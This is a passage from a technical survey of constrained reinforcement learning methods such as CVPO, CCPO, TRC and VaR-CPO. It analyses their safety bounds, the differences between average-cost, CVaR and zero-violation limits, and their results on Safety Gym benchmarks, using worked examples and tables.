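A safe q can produce an unsafe policy if the policy network cannot represent q. Suppose a vehicle has an obstacle straight ahead. The action a is the steering angle, negative for left and positive for right, and the vehicle hits the obstacle if a is between −0.5 and 0.5. Let q put half its weight near −1 and half near +1, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each peak. Almost no actions sampled from q cause a collision.

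The normal distribution with the highest likelihood has the same mean and variance as q. Its mean is 0, so its most probable action is to drive straight at the obstacle. Its standard deviation is about 1, and about 38 per cent of its actions cause a collision.

The result depends on the direction of the KL divergence. Maximum likelihood minimises KL(q‖π_θ), which becomes very large if the policy gives little probability to actions that are likely under q. The policy therefore has to cover both peaks, even if that also covers the gap between them. The FOCOPS method of Zhang and colleagues instead minimises KL(π_θ‖q), which penalises a policy for taking actions that are unlikely under q, so the best fit is a narrow distribution around one peak.

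| Fitted policy | KL(q‖π_θ), used by CVPO | KL(π_θ‖q), used by FOCOPS | Actions that hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, deviation 1 | 1.6 | 18 | 38% |
| Mean 1, deviation 0.1 | 99 | 0.7 | Almost none |

The FOCOPS direction is safer in this example, but a policy that settles on one peak stops trying the other, which may be better. Abdolmaleki and colleagues chose the covering direction for the M-step partly because it makes the policy less likely to lose its randomness too early.

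The E-step's trust region makes such an extreme q unlikely, except in rare states, which have little weight in the average. If the current policy has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a KL limit of 0.1 lets q reduce the share of collisions from 38 per cent to no lower than about 18 per cent. Fitting a normal distribution to that q, with no second trust region, widens the standard deviation to 1.14 and raises the share to 34 per cent, which undoes nearly four fifths of the improvement.

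The second trust region protects a policy that is already fairly safe. Suppose the current policy steers right, with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.25, so that 2.3 per cent of its actions cause a collision. Fitting it fully to the two-peaked q would raise the collision rate to 38 per cent. Moving the mean and standard deviation towards that fit only as far as CVPO's limits allow raises the rate to 2.6 per cent. The agent can then collect new data and correct its critics before the policy gets much worse.

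This protection is incomplete because many small updates in the same direction could still lead to the unsafe fit, and the M-step limits apply only to averages over states. The limits also slow improvement and cannot help a policy that is already centred on the obstacle.

### A rising ELBO can hide a falling reward

Liu and colleagues prove that the ELBO never falls from one iteration to the next, provided that a safe q can be reached each time. The ELBO is the reward of q minus η times the divergence of q from the policy, plus the prior term. Liu and colleagues describe the result as a monotonic improvement guarantee for the reward, but no term in the ELBO is the reward of the policy the agent acts with.

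For example, suppose three actions have rewards of 1, −2 and 0, and the network has to give the first two the same probability. The policy starts by giving each action a probability of one third, so its average reward is −0.33. With η = 0.5 and no cost limit, q gives the first action a probability of 0.88. The closest policy the network can represent is (0.44, 0.44, 0.12). Without the prior term, the ELBO rises from 0.51 to 0.58, but the policy's average reward falls to −0.44 because the second action has also become more likely.

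The E-step's KL limit reduces this risk. In this example, a limit of 0.1 raises the temperature η to about 2.5, and the fitted policy's reward then increases very slightly instead of falling. But the proof assumes a fixed temperature, while the algorithm solves for a new one at every update, so the quantity that is supposed to rise changes each time.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues prove a more limited result for a variant of MPO with no informative prior. They show that the ELBO does not fall if the M-step takes a short enough gradient step. Their proof accounts for the E-step's use of the old policy's values, but it covers only the ELBO, not the policy's reward.

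### A cost bound that does not depend on q

For a policy that starts within the cost limit d, Liu and colleagues prove that one M-step leads to a cost of at most

J_C(π′) ≤ d + [(1 − γ) + √(2δ_M) γ] ε_C/(1 − γ)²

As in CPO's bound, ε_C is the largest average cost advantage. With γ = 0.99 and δ_M = 0.01, the allowance above d is about 1,500 ε_C, compared with 1,400 ε_C for CPO.

The extra 100 ε_C arises because CPO keeps the surrogate cost within the limit, while the M-step does not constrain cost at all. The proof therefore has to cover the case where the new policy's average cost advantage is as high as ε_C in every state. With the limits used in CVPO's experiments, which total 0.0011, the allowance is about 564 ε_C, compared with 464 ε_C for CPO.

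This extra term matters more as the updates get smaller, because halving the change in the policy halves the term but cuts CPO's allowance to a quarter. CVPO's bound therefore permits cost to rise in proportion to the size of the update, whereas CPO's surrogate constraint rules out such an increase apart from estimation errors.

The bound also applies to every policy in the M-step's trust region, whether or not it resembles q, so it would hold even if the E-step had chosen the most dangerous actions available. It is therefore no evidence that fitting the network to a safe distribution makes the policy safer. The bound also assumes that the KL divergence is averaged over the states the current policy visits, whereas CVPO averages it over the replay buffer.

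### Whether the next update can recover

Liu and colleagues also claim that CVPO can recover from a bad M-step if δ_M is smaller than the E-step's KL limit, δ_E. Suppose the old policy was safe and the new one is not. The divergence of the old policy from the new one is at most δ_M, so the old policy lies within the next E-step's trust region. That E-step therefore has at least one safe q available, however badly the network fitted the previous q.

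This argument depends on the direction of the KL divergence in the second trust region. The M-step limits KL(π‖π_θ), which is the same divergence that the next E-step would measure for a return to π.

For normal distributions and small updates, Liu and colleagues extend the argument to two bad M-steps in a row if δ_M is less than an eighth of δ_E. This condition is stricter than necessary. Small KL divergences behave like squared distances, so n equal steps in the same direction produce a divergence of about n²δ_M. With δ_M = 0.0011 and δ_E = 0.1, the E-step could still reach the old policy after about nine updates.

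The claim concerns the next q, not the next policy. Even if the E-step finds a safe q, the M-step moves the policy only a short distance towards it, so the agent may keep exceeding the limit for several updates.

The proof also has a gap, because it assumes the old policy is feasible on the grounds that its true cost is within the limit, but the next E-step evaluates that policy with the new policy's cost values. In the two-state version of the circle task, this mismatch meant that the E-step had no feasible distribution once the probability of drifting out reached 0.06. The rise from 0.05 to 0.06 is a divergence of only 0.0009, so recovery can fail even when the old policy is safe and well within the trust region.

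### The experiments of 2022

Liu and colleagues tested CVPO on five simulated navigation tasks with ten random seeds. Car-Circle repeated the circle task with a car. In the Goal tasks, a point robot or a car had to reach a series of buttons while avoiding fixed obstacles and wrong buttons. The Button tasks added moving obstacles. To speed up training, the researchers shortened the episodes and fixed the layout of the Goal tasks, so the scores are not directly comparable with those from the standard versions.

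The on-policy baselines were CPO and primal-dual versions of TRPO and PPO. CVPO reached the same reward with 100 to 1,000 times fewer cumulative violations. Its reward was comparable to that of TRPO trained without a cost limit. CPO exceeded the cost limit in the Goal and Button tasks, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its approximation errors.

They also compared costs during the last fifth of training. CVPO met the limit more reliably than most baselines, and at least three quarters of its recorded costs were below the limit. This does not support their conclusion that CVPO satisfies the constraint in each state. The E-step only limits an average over a batch of states, and a low cost in most episodes does not show that every state is safe.

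The method needs its second trust region, the KL limit in the M-step, to perform well. When Liu and colleagues removed this limit in a separate test, the agent failed to meet the cost limit in Car-Button and earned little reward in Car-Circle and Point-Goal. They explain that the network overfits to the current batch, which also stops it from exploring better routes.

### Reused data or inference

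The factor of 100 to 1,000 comes from a comparison with on-policy methods, which need far more steps to learn, so much of the gain is probably due to the replay buffer. MPO's results without a cost limit support this explanation. In several tasks, PPO took about ten times as long to converge as the off-policy methods, including those that did not treat control as inference.

Liu and colleagues' off-policy baselines are a better test. They combined three standard algorithms (SAC, DDPG and TD3) with the PID controller for the cost multiplier. Like CVPO, they reused data, and they had the same network sizes, discount factor and rule for training the cost critic. CVPO still met the cost limit more reliably while earning a high reward. At the end of training, the off-policy baselines controlled cost less well than the on-policy ones, so reusing data does not by itself explain CVPO's safety.

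This comparison does not isolate the effect of inference either. CVPO solves for the cost multiplier at every update, has two trust regions, and fits the policy to weighted actions instead of sending gradients through the critics. Any of these could account for the difference. The baselines did not include a version of MPO with a stored cost multiplier, which would have kept the two stages and trust regions but removed the exact solution for ν.

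Tests of MPO suggest that the separate stages mainly affect learning speed. When Abdolmaleki and colleagues replaced the non-parametric q with a parametric one, final performance fell only slightly, but learning was slower because the parametric version needed a tighter KL limit. When they replaced the automatic KL limit with a fixed reward for randomness, the method needed tuning for each task. The evidence therefore supports the combination of stored data, small policy changes and a freshly calculated multiplier more strongly than it supports the inference view.

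### One policy for many cost limits

CVPO's E-step can solve for any cost limit, so it can be used to train one policy for several limits at once. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses this property in its method, CCPO. An autonomous vehicle could then use a lower risk limit in a crowded city than on an empty motorway, without retraining.

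The policy receives the limit d as an extra input. For each of several limits, the E-step calculates a separate q with its own multipliers. The M-step then fits one network to all of these distributions and restricts the KL divergence for each limit.

The main difficulty is estimating reward and cost for limits at which the agent has never collected data. CCPO assumes that each critic has the form

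Q(s, a | d) = ψ(s, a)ᵀ z(d)

The features ψ depend only on the state and action, and the weights z depend only on the limit d. If z changes smoothly with d, data collected at a few limits can determine the values in between. Assuming that this factorisation is correct and that z is close to a polynomial in d, Yao and colleagues prove a bound on the excess cost that shrinks as the number of training limits grows.

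They collected data at cost limits of 20, 40 and 60 and tested the policy at 13 limits from 10 to 70, with five seeds. In the tasks, simulated balls, cars, drones and ants had to run between boundaries or around a circle. One baseline was a primal-dual version of SAC that received the limit as an input. Another trained a separate TRPO policy for each of the three limits and blended the two nearest ones. The table shows the average amount by which cost exceeded the limit, including results for CCPO with one or the other of its two components removed.

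| Task | CCPO | SAC with limit as input | Blended TRPO | CCPO without factorised critics | CCPO without conditioned inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 0.59 | 5.32 | 4.50 | 0.60 | 1.44 |
| Car-Circle | 1.60 | 12.18 | 7.84 | 6.42 | 1.66 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.32 | 13.24 | 6.55 | 8.67 | 2.36 |
| Drone-Run | 0.23 | 8.66 | 47.97 | 3.28 | 0.81 |
| Ant-Run | 3.13 | 8.47 | 0.22 | 10.66 | 3.51 |

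CCPO had the smallest excess in every task except Ant-Run, where the blended policies were safer but earned 5 per cent less reward. Blending worked especially badly in Drone-Run, probably because the average of two safe control signals can be unsafe for a drone. Using six TRPO policies instead of three reduced their average excess over four tasks from 16.7 to 12.5, still far above CCPO's 0.7.

In four of the five tasks, removing the factorised critics increased the excess more than removing the conditioned inference did. Accurate cost estimates therefore contributed more to safety than the inference step did. Both components mattered for reward. In Ant-Run, for example, reward fell from 661 to 429 without the factorised critics and to 466 without the conditioned inference.

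### Variational methods in 2025 and 2026

Later work has applied the two-stage approach to policies that can represent more than one peak. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (2026) extends CVPO to actions that combine a discrete mode with continuous controls. Its E-step jointly reweights the modes and the controls within each mode. If "pass on the left" and "pass on the right" were separate modes, each could have its own normal distribution, and the fitted policy would no longer fill the gap between them.

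The paper also states the limits of the E-step more explicitly. The state distribution and both critics stay fixed throughout each cycle, and each E-step has its own cost threshold. The formula for the best q applies only if the dual function reaches its minimum at a positive temperature. This condition fails when no distribution in the trust region is safe enough.

*FLAG* (2026) uses the same kind of E-step and weighted maximum likelihood with a flow policy, which turns random noise into an action through a learned transformation. A flow policy can have several peaks without predefined modes, so it might fix the fitting problem. However, *FLAG* has no cost limit, so it provides no evidence about safety.

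The same problem can arise in methods that plan ahead instead of training a policy. *Safe Beyond the Horizon* (2025) presents a controller that repeatedly samples action sequences and fits a normal distribution to the ones most likely to succeed. It minimises the divergence in the same direction as CVPO's M-step but keeps the covariance fixed, so the best mean is the average of the successful sequences. If half of them pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, that average can lead into the obstacle.

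*Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) uses demonstrations of safe behaviour and adds a second event to the inference problem at each time step, which occurs when the agent satisfies the constraints. The derivation conditions on this event at every step and assumes a deterministic environment, which rules out success through luck. CVPO instead limits only the expected total cost.

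## Average cost, rare disasters and zero violations

CPO, FOCOPS, CVPO and most of their successors limit an expected cost, which is an average over many episodes. A common benchmark limit is 25 unsafe steps per episode. A policy that takes 500 unsafe steps in one episode out of 20 and none in the rest averages 25, so it meets this limit. The table compares it with two other policies that have the same average.

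| Unsafe steps | Average | Variance | Average of the worst 5% of episodes | Episodes without an unsafe step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 in every episode | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0% |
| 50 in half of the episodes | 25 | 625 | 50 | 50% |
| 500 in one episode of 20 | 25 | 11,875 | 500 | 95% |

A limit on average cost does not distinguish between the three policies, and stronger safety criteria rank them in different orders. The steady policy is best when judged by variance or by the worst episodes, but the policy with the rare disaster has the most episodes without a violation.

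Experiments also show that methods with the same average cost can differ in the share of episodes they complete without a violation. On one navigation task, Wagner and colleagues found that PCPO and SB-TRPO both had an average cost of 18, but PCPO completed 81 per cent of its episodes without a violation, compared with 68 per cent for SB-TRPO.

### Discounted limits and undiscounted counts

The theory bounds discounted cost, but papers usually report the number of unsafe steps in an episode. With γ = 0.99, an unsafe step at the start of an episode adds 1 to the discounted cost, and one at step 500 adds less than 0.007.

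Suppose an agent is unsafe throughout the second half of every 1,000-step episode. It takes 500 unsafe steps per episode, but its discounted cost is only 0.65. CVPO converts a limit of 25 unsafe steps into a discounted limit of 2.5, so this agent passes. An agent that takes 25 unsafe steps at the start of each episode has a discounted cost of 22 and fails.

CVPO is less exposed to this problem than CPO because its E-step averages the cost critic over stored states from all parts of an episode, and the critic's discounting restarts at each state.

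### Limiting the worst episodes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes, where the designer chooses α. For the policy with the rare disaster, CVaR is 500 at α = 0.05. At α = 0.125 it is 200, because the worst eighth of episodes then includes some that cost nothing.

Kim and Oh (2022), in *TRC*, put this measure into a trust region update. They assume that an episode's discounted cost follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which gives

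CVaR = μ + kσ

The factor k depends only on α, and is 1.65 at α = 0.125 and 2.06 at α = 0.05. For the rare-disaster policy, σ is 109, so the formula gives 204 at α = 0.125, close to the true 200. At α = 0.05 it gives 250, half the true value. The formula can also overestimate. If the disaster costs 2,500 and happens once in 100 episodes, the formula gives 435 at α = 0.125, while the true value is still 200.

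To estimate σ, TRC trains an additional critic S that predicts the square of the future cost. If the immediate cost is c and the later cost is C′, the square of c + γC′ is c² + 2γcC′ + γ²C′². The training target for S is therefore

c² + 2γc V_C(s′) + γ² S(s′)

where s′ is the next state and V_C is the ordinary cost critic. TRC builds a surrogate for the mean and another for the mean square, combines them into a surrogate for CVaR, and then linearises it and solves the update as CPO does. If no policy in the trust region meets the limit, a recovery step lowers the CVaR surrogate alone.

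Kim and Oh prove a bound on the new policy's CVaR that depends on the normal assumption and on the total variation in the worst state. They drop the total variation term from the practical update, arguing that it is small inside a trust region. This simplification is less accurate here than in CPO, whose surrogate has the right gradient at the current policy, because TRC's surrogate for the mean square omits the product of the costs before and after a decision, which changes in direct proportion to the policy.

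A two-step run shows how much this can matter. The first step always costs 1. At the second, the agent picks with equal probability between an action that costs 1 and one that costs nothing. With γ = 1 and α = 0.125, the CVaR formula gives 2.32. Raising the probability of the costly action to 0.6 raises it to 2.41, but TRC's surrogate predicts a fall to 1.93. The costly action increases the squared total cost by 3, from 1 to 4, but the surrogate includes only 1 of that increase. The error is small when most runs have accumulated little cost before the decision, as in a navigation task where collisions are rare.

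### TRC in simulation and on a robot

Kim and Oh trained three simulated robots to reach goals among eight hazard areas, using five random seeds, α = 0.125 and a limit of 0.025 per step. The table shows the share of steps that broke the constraint.

| Robot | TRC average | TRC CVaR | CPO average | CPO CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 0.003 | 0.017 | 0.020 | 0.058 |
| Car | 0.002 | 0.016 | 0.011 | 0.041 |
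| Doggo (four legs) | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.021 | 0.056 |

CPO's averages were all below 0.025, but its CVaR was well above it. Kim and Oh tried three average limits for CPO, from 0.005 to 0.025, and reported the best result. They calculated the CVaR values from the mean and variance with the same formula, which assumes a normal distribution, so the table does not test that formula. The agents trained on a smooth cost that rose as they approached a hazard, not on the violations reported in the table.

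They then trained policies in simulation for a wheeled Jackal robot and ran them on the real robot without further training. TRC hit no obstacles in its 10 runs, while CPO collided in 4. WCSAC, an off-policy method that limits CVaR with a Lagrange multiplier, also had no collisions, but its average reward was −0.6, compared with 12.5 for TRC. During training, a collision ended the episode and added a cost equal to the number of remaining steps, so collisions gave the costs a heavy tail of the kind CVaR measures. Ten runs are few, however, since a robot that collides in 26 per cent of its runs still has about a 5 per cent chance of completing ten without a collision.

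### Limiting the chance of a bad episode

For some systems the size of the excess hardly matters, because any cost above a threshold ℓ means failure. The natural constraint is then

P(C ≥ ℓ) ≤ ε

where C is the discounted cost of an episode and ε is the acceptable probability of failure. This is a value-at-risk (VaR) constraint. It ignores how bad a failure is, so a disaster that costs 5,000 counts the same as one that costs 500. Keeping CVaR at α = ε within ℓ also keeps the probability of exceeding ℓ within ε, so CVaR is the stricter choice.

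The simplest way to impose this constraint is to assign a cost of 1 to episodes that cross the threshold and 0 to all others, and then apply CPO. But the agent then learns about danger only from episodes that cross it. *Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) presents VaR-CPO, which replaces the probability of crossing the threshold with a formula that uses only the mean and variance of the cost.

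The formula comes from the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, also known as Cantelli's inequality. If the mean μ is below the threshold, then

P(C ≥ ℓ) ≤ σ²/(σ² + (ℓ − μ)²)

The formula has a short proof. For any u ≥ 0, the square (C − μ + u)² has average σ² + u², and it is at least (ℓ − μ + u)² whenever C reaches ℓ. The probability that C reaches ℓ is therefore at most (σ² + u²)/(ℓ − μ + u)². This ratio is smallest at u = σ²/(ℓ − μ), which gives the formula.

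For the rare-disaster policy, σ² is 11,875 and ℓ − μ is 475 when the threshold is 500. The bound is 11,875/237,500, or 5 per cent, which equals the true probability. The mean and variance alone can't give a tighter bound, because this policy attains it. At a threshold of 100, the bound rises to 68 per cent, but the true probability is still 5 per cent.

Requiring the bound to be at most ε is equivalent to

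μ + σ√(1/ε − 1) ≤ ℓ

This has the same form as TRC's constraint but needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, which makes it conservative. With ε = 0.05, the mean must be 4.36 standard deviations below the threshold, whereas 1.64 would be enough for a normal distribution. If ℓ = 100 and σ = 10, VaR-CPO accepts a mean of up to about 56, while a normally distributed cost would be safe with a mean of up to about 84.

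### From the formula to an update

The variance depends on the square of a whole episode's cost, which is not a sum of separate costs for each step. Tangri and Calliess make it one by adding the discounted cost so far, y, and the current discount to the state. At step t, the square grows by

γ^t (γ^t c² + 2yc)

In the two-step example, y is 1 at the second step, so the costly action adds 1 + 2 = 3, which includes the product that TRC's surrogate misses. The agent also needs y to act well, because it should behave differently when it is one unit below the threshold than when it has its whole allowance left. Under an average limit, by contrast, past costs don't affect the best next action.

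Even with the larger state, no cost per step can represent the square of the mean, because that square is the average product of the costs of two independent episodes. VaR-CPO estimates it by squaring the usual surrogate for the mean, then linearises the whole constraint and passes it to CPO's solver.

The squared form of the constraint fails when the mean μ is above the threshold ℓ, because (ℓ − μ)² then grows as the policy becomes more dangerous. In that case, VaR-CPO temporarily replaces the constraint with an ordinary limit on the mean. A later version of the paper, which renames the method Canary, also applies the limit on the mean in normal updates.

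The worst-case bound contains CPO's multiplier, √(2δ)γ/(1 − γ)², and further terms proportional to 1/ε. Setting ε = 0.05 multiplies those further terms by about 20, which makes the guarantee even looser than CPO's. The bound limits how far the new policy can violate the variance-based constraint, but it does not directly limit the probability of failure.

### The claim of zero violations

Tangri and Calliess first tested VaR-CPO on IcyLake, a 4 × 4 grid that the agent has to cross. A tile of deep snow always costs 2. A tile of ice costs 0.5 but has a 10 per cent chance of a slip, which adds 10, so its average cost is only 1.5. The constraint was to keep the 95th percentile of an episode's cost below 15.

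On a path of six tiles, for example, ice costs 9 on average and snow costs 12. The icy path costs more than 15 if the agent slips at least twice, which happens about 11 per cent of the time, while the snowy path never exceeds 15. CPO and unconstrained PPO took the shortest path, across the ice. Only VaR-CPO switched entirely to snow. CPPO, a version of PPO with a CVaR limit, met the constraint on average but still sometimes violated it.

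In the second task, EcoAnt, a simulated ant had to run forward without emptying its battery, though the constraint allowed it to run out in 10 per cent of episodes. With a battery of 500 units, the agents were safe from the start, and VaR-CPO never emptied the battery during training, while CPO and CPPO did. With a battery of 50 units, the agents started out unsafe, and VaR-CPO was the only method to control energy use while earning a competitive reward.

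The abstract describes this as zero violations during training "in feasible environments". The evidence comes from five seeds in one continuous-control setting, where the initial policy was already safe. The constraint allowed one failure in ten episodes, so the record of none is due to the conservative formula, which kept the mean about three standard deviations below the threshold.

CPO was at a disadvantage in EcoAnt because its only cost signal was battery depletion, while VaR-CPO and CPPO received the energy used at every step. This difference is also the main argument for VaR-CPO. The later version counts how many episodes in a batch help to estimate each constraint. If 1 per cent of episodes fail, about 2 in a batch of 200 help to estimate the failure count, about 10 help to estimate CVaR at ε = 0.05, and all 200 help to estimate the mean and variance, provided that every episode has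 some cost.

The advantage disappears when ordinary episodes have no cost. In the 1-in-20 example, a batch of 20 episodes has a 36 per cent chance of missing the disaster, and the estimated mean and variance are then both zero. VaR-CPO can predict the risk of an empty battery from ordinary energy use, but not the risk of a collision when the recorded costs show no sign of it beforehand.

### A limit of zero

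Wagner and colleagues argue that no number of catastrophic failures is acceptable, so the constraint should rule out unsafe events entirely. Because costs cannot be negative, this is equivalent to requiring an expected cost of exactly zero. A rare disaster would make the expected cost positive, even with discounting, since every step still has a positive weight.

CPO and its relatives can accept a limit of zero as an input, but much of their machinery assumes a positive one:

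- In a primal-dual method, the cost multiplier ν can only rise, because cost never falls below a limit of zero. If it starts too low, the agent behaves unsafely for a long time, and if it starts too high, nothing ever corrects the excess caution.
- No policy is strictly below the limit. The feasible set therefore has no interior, and Slater's condition, which CPO and CVPO use to guarantee suitable multipliers, fails.
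- C-TRPO's barrier measures the margin below the limit, and that margin is never positive.
- CVPO's formula multiplies each action's probability by a positive weight. With finite multipliers, it can make a dangerous action rare but can never remove it, so the expected cost stays above zero.

The Cantelli bound has a similar problem. At ε = 0.001, the mean cost must be almost 32 standard deviations below the threshold, and as ε approaches zero, only a policy with no variance in cost can satisfy the bound.

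With a zero limit, CPO's recovery steps can also trap it in a policy that is safe but earns little reward. SB-TRPO was designed to avoid this problem.

Allowing a small positive cost does not reliably solve the problem. When Wagner and colleagues raised the cost limit for the other methods from 0 to 15, those methods became much less safe on the easier tasks without earning substantially more reward. On the harder tasks, they earned modestly more reward but were clearly less safe. Wagner and colleagues conclude that a positive limit mixes up what the designer wants with a setting the algorithm needs.

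A zero limit is also hard to verify. If a policy completes 1,000 episodes without a violation, its true failure rate could still be about 0.3 per cent. As a policy improves, violations become rarer and the data contain less information about them. Wagner and colleagues suspect that this lack of signal, together with noisy gradients, explains why no method reached near-perfect safety on their harder tasks. They recommend additional safeguards when deploying an agent.

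Their goal covers only the finished policy, and they assume that training takes place in a simulator. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) sets the stricter goal of visiting no unsafe state during training either. The method starts from a behaviour policy that is already safe and random enough to explore. For discrete actions, the learned policy multiplies the behaviour policy's probabilities by exponential weights, much as FOCOPS and CVPO do. These weights never change which actions have nonzero probability. This prevents CVPO from removing a dangerous action, but here it means that the learned policy can only produce runs that the safe behaviour policy could also have produced.

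This guarantee requires a safe policy to start from, and finding one is the hardest part. Lim and colleagues build one from a hand-designed controller or a dataset of safe behaviour. They acknowledge that a network fitted to such a dataset can still assign some probability to unsafe states, and in practice their formulation allows a small chance of visiting them.

### Whether CVPO is safe in every state

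A limit can also apply to each state separately, so that the expected future cost is acceptable whatever state the agent is in. Liu and colleagues write that CVPO satisfies constraints in this "state-wise" sense, and that its baselines satisfy them only in expectation.

The evidence is a box plot of the costs late in training, at least three quarters of which were below the limit. Such a plot contains no information about individual states and is a poor test for rare disasters. For the policy that causes 500 unsafe steps once in 20 episodes, the third quartile of the cost per episode is zero.

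They attribute the result to the E-step, which computes action probabilities for each state. But the E-step's cost limit applies only to the batch average. If 299 states have an expected future cost of 2 and one has a cost of 100, the average is about 2.3, which meets a limit of 2.5.

The appendix describes a version that would come closer to the claim by solving for separate multipliers in each state, which amounts to a batch size of one. Liu and colleagues prefer the batch version because it takes less computation and is less sensitive to errors in the critics. None of their theorems covers a limit in each state. Such a limit would be impossible to meet in states where harm is already unavoidable, and it would still allow rare disasters, because the expected future cost from a state is itself an average.

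### When an average is the right limit

An average limit suits costs that add up and that someone can pay for, such as energy, wear or repairs. Over 10,000 episodes, the policy with the rare disaster has an expected total cost of 250,000, with a standard deviation of about 11,000. The owner of a large fleet could budget for this almost as easily as for a steady 25 per episode. The average is also the easiest of these quantities to estimate, and it fits the trust region theory without further assumptions.

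Whether an average limit is enough depends on whether one robot bears the total cost or many share it. Wagner and colleagues give a robot's battery use as an example of a cost that an average limit handles well, provided that the robot finishes its mission before the battery runs out. Tangri and Calliess treat an empty battery as a catastrophic failure and limit its probability. An average limit is enough for a fleet's electricity bill, but a single robot far from its charger cannot use the energy that other robots saved.

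No reduction in harm elsewhere makes up for a collision with a person, which is the strongest reason to aim for zero violations. Even then, meeting a zero limit doesn't show that a robot is useful, because one that never moves may also meet it.

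## How the methods compare in shared tests

The papers that introduced these methods used different tasks, cost limits and training lengths, so their scores are hard to compare. Shared benchmarks remove some of these differences, but their results still depend on the cost limit and on whether a study measures cost at the end of training or throughout it.

### Safety Gym and Safety Gymnasium

Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym, a set of 18 simulated control tasks with separate reward and cost functions, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The layout changes at random in every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route. The researchers expected reinforcement learning to move from simulators to training in the real world, where mistakes do real harm. OpenAI's release announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a self-driving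 car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them.

The benchmark's successor is Safety-Gymnasium (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Most later comparisons use its navigation and velocity tasks. In the navigation tasks, a robot reaches goals, presses buttons, pushes a box or drives in a circle while avoiding hazards or staying within boundaries. In the velocity tasks, a robot runs or swims under a speed limit. The usual cost limit is 25 per episode.

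Ray and colleagues recommended three measures: the final policy's reward, its cost, and the average cost over all of training, which they call the cost rate. Milosevic and colleagues use cost regret, which counts only the cost above the limit. Suppose the limit is 25, and one agent has a cost of 25 at every iteration while another alternates between 0 and 50. Both have a cost rate of 25, but the first has no cost regret, while the second adds 25 to its cost regret every second iteration.

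### The 2019 result and CPO's own paper

In 2019, Ray and colleagues compared CPO with versions of TRPO and PPO that adjust a stored cost multiplier. To their surprise, CPO performed poorly compared with these simple Lagrangian methods. According to Zhao and colleagues, the results show that CPO sacrificed safety to keep its reward close to that of an unconstrained agent, especially with complex robots.

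The CPO paper had reported the opposite two years earlier, finding that CPO held cost near the limit more steadily than a primal-dual method. Joshua Achiam co-wrote both papers, so rivalry between research groups does not explain the difference in results.

The tasks are a more likely explanation. The 2017 Circle task had fixed boundaries, and cost shaping helped CPO. Safety Gym moves the hazards in every episode, which makes an action's effect on cost harder to predict. Wagner and colleagues point out another difficulty in Safety Gymnasium's Goal and Push tasks, where cost arises only when the robot touches a hazard, so the data contain little information about near misses.

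CPO also does not track past errors, so a persistent error in its estimates can keep the cost slightly above the limit. A stored multiplier reacts slowly, but it keeps rising for as long as the measured cost exceeds the limit, whatever the reason.

### Ten methods with a positive limit

Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other methods on four velocity and four navigation tasks from Safety Gymnasium. They trained each method for 10 million steps with five random seeds. Their main scores are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results. On this measure, C-TRPO and TRPO-Lagrangian were within the limit at the end of training, while CPO and CUP were not.

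The table gives more detail on nine of the ten methods. For each, it shows the number of tasks in which the final cost was at most 25 and the total reported cost regret over all eight tasks. P3O is a penalty method, and PID Lagrangian is the method of Stooke and colleagues.

| Method | Tasks within the limit at the end | Total cost regret |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 7 of 8 | 34,700 |
| P3O | 6 of 8 | 15,800 |
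| C-TRPO | 5 of 8 | 14,400 |
| PCPO | 5 of 8 | 17,700 |
| PID Lagrangian | 5 of 8 | 18,100 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 4 of 8 | 49,800 |
| CPO | 3 of 8 | 19,700 |
| FOCOPS | 3 of 8 | 36,200 |
| CUP | 3 of 8 | 56,700 |

TRPO-Lagrangian met the limit most often at the end of training, but its total regret was well above CPO's. CPO finished over the limit in five tasks, two of them by less than 1. This helps to reconcile the 2017 and 2019 papers, because a Lagrangian method can be safer than CPO after training and still cause more harm during it.

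CarButton, the task with the largest violations, weighs heavily in the totals, accounting for 12,100 of P3O's 15,800. On the interquartile mean, P3O had lower regret than C-TRPO, but it stayed far below the limit and earned less reward.

C-TRPO's advantage over CPO came almost entirely from the velocity tasks, where its regret totalled about 1,600, compared with 6,200 for CPO. In the four navigation tasks, C-TRPO's regret totalled 12,900 and CPO's 13,500, and C-TRPO ended over the cost limit in three of them. Its final cost in CarButton was 36.8.

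In a separate test, Belouadah and colleagues used C-TRPO as a baseline for CSPO. C-TRPO met the cost limit of 25 in all five velocity tasks but exceeded it in three of four navigation tasks, including CarButton, where its cost was 34.8. The velocity results agree with the earlier ones, which is useful evidence because Belouadah and colleagues had no reason to favor C-TRPO.

Other results agree less well. In HalfCheetah, FOCOPS had a final cost of 36.9 in the tests by Milosevic and colleagues and 20.3 in those by Belouadah and colleagues, with similar rewards. The tests used five seeds per method, so a result for a single task is weak evidence about the method.

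### Eleven methods with a limit of zero

Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten other methods on five navigation tasks and two velocity tasks. They set the cost limit to zero and trained each method for 20 million steps with five seeds. For the Goal and Push tasks they chose the hardest level, which has the most hazards.

The tests measured safety as the share of episodes without any violation. They measured usefulness as the safe reward, which is the average return when every episode with a violation counts as 0. The table shows the results for Point Goal, where a simple robot has to reach a goal without touching hazards.

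| Method | Episodes without a violation | Safe reward | Ordinary reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 1.6 | 2.4 | 18 |
| CPO | 86% | −1.3 | −1.5 | 9.3 |
| C-TRPO | 88% | −2.2 | −2.5 | 8.7 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 79% | 0.09 | 0.11 | 17 |
| FOCOPS | 34% | 2.2 | 6.5 | 88 |

The robot earns reward for moving towards the goal and loses it for moving away, so CPO and C-TRPO, which had negative scores, did worse than a robot that stood still. FOCOPS reached the goal more often but had violations in about two thirds of its episodes. SB-TRPO had the highest safe reward of any method that completed at least half of its episodes without a violation.

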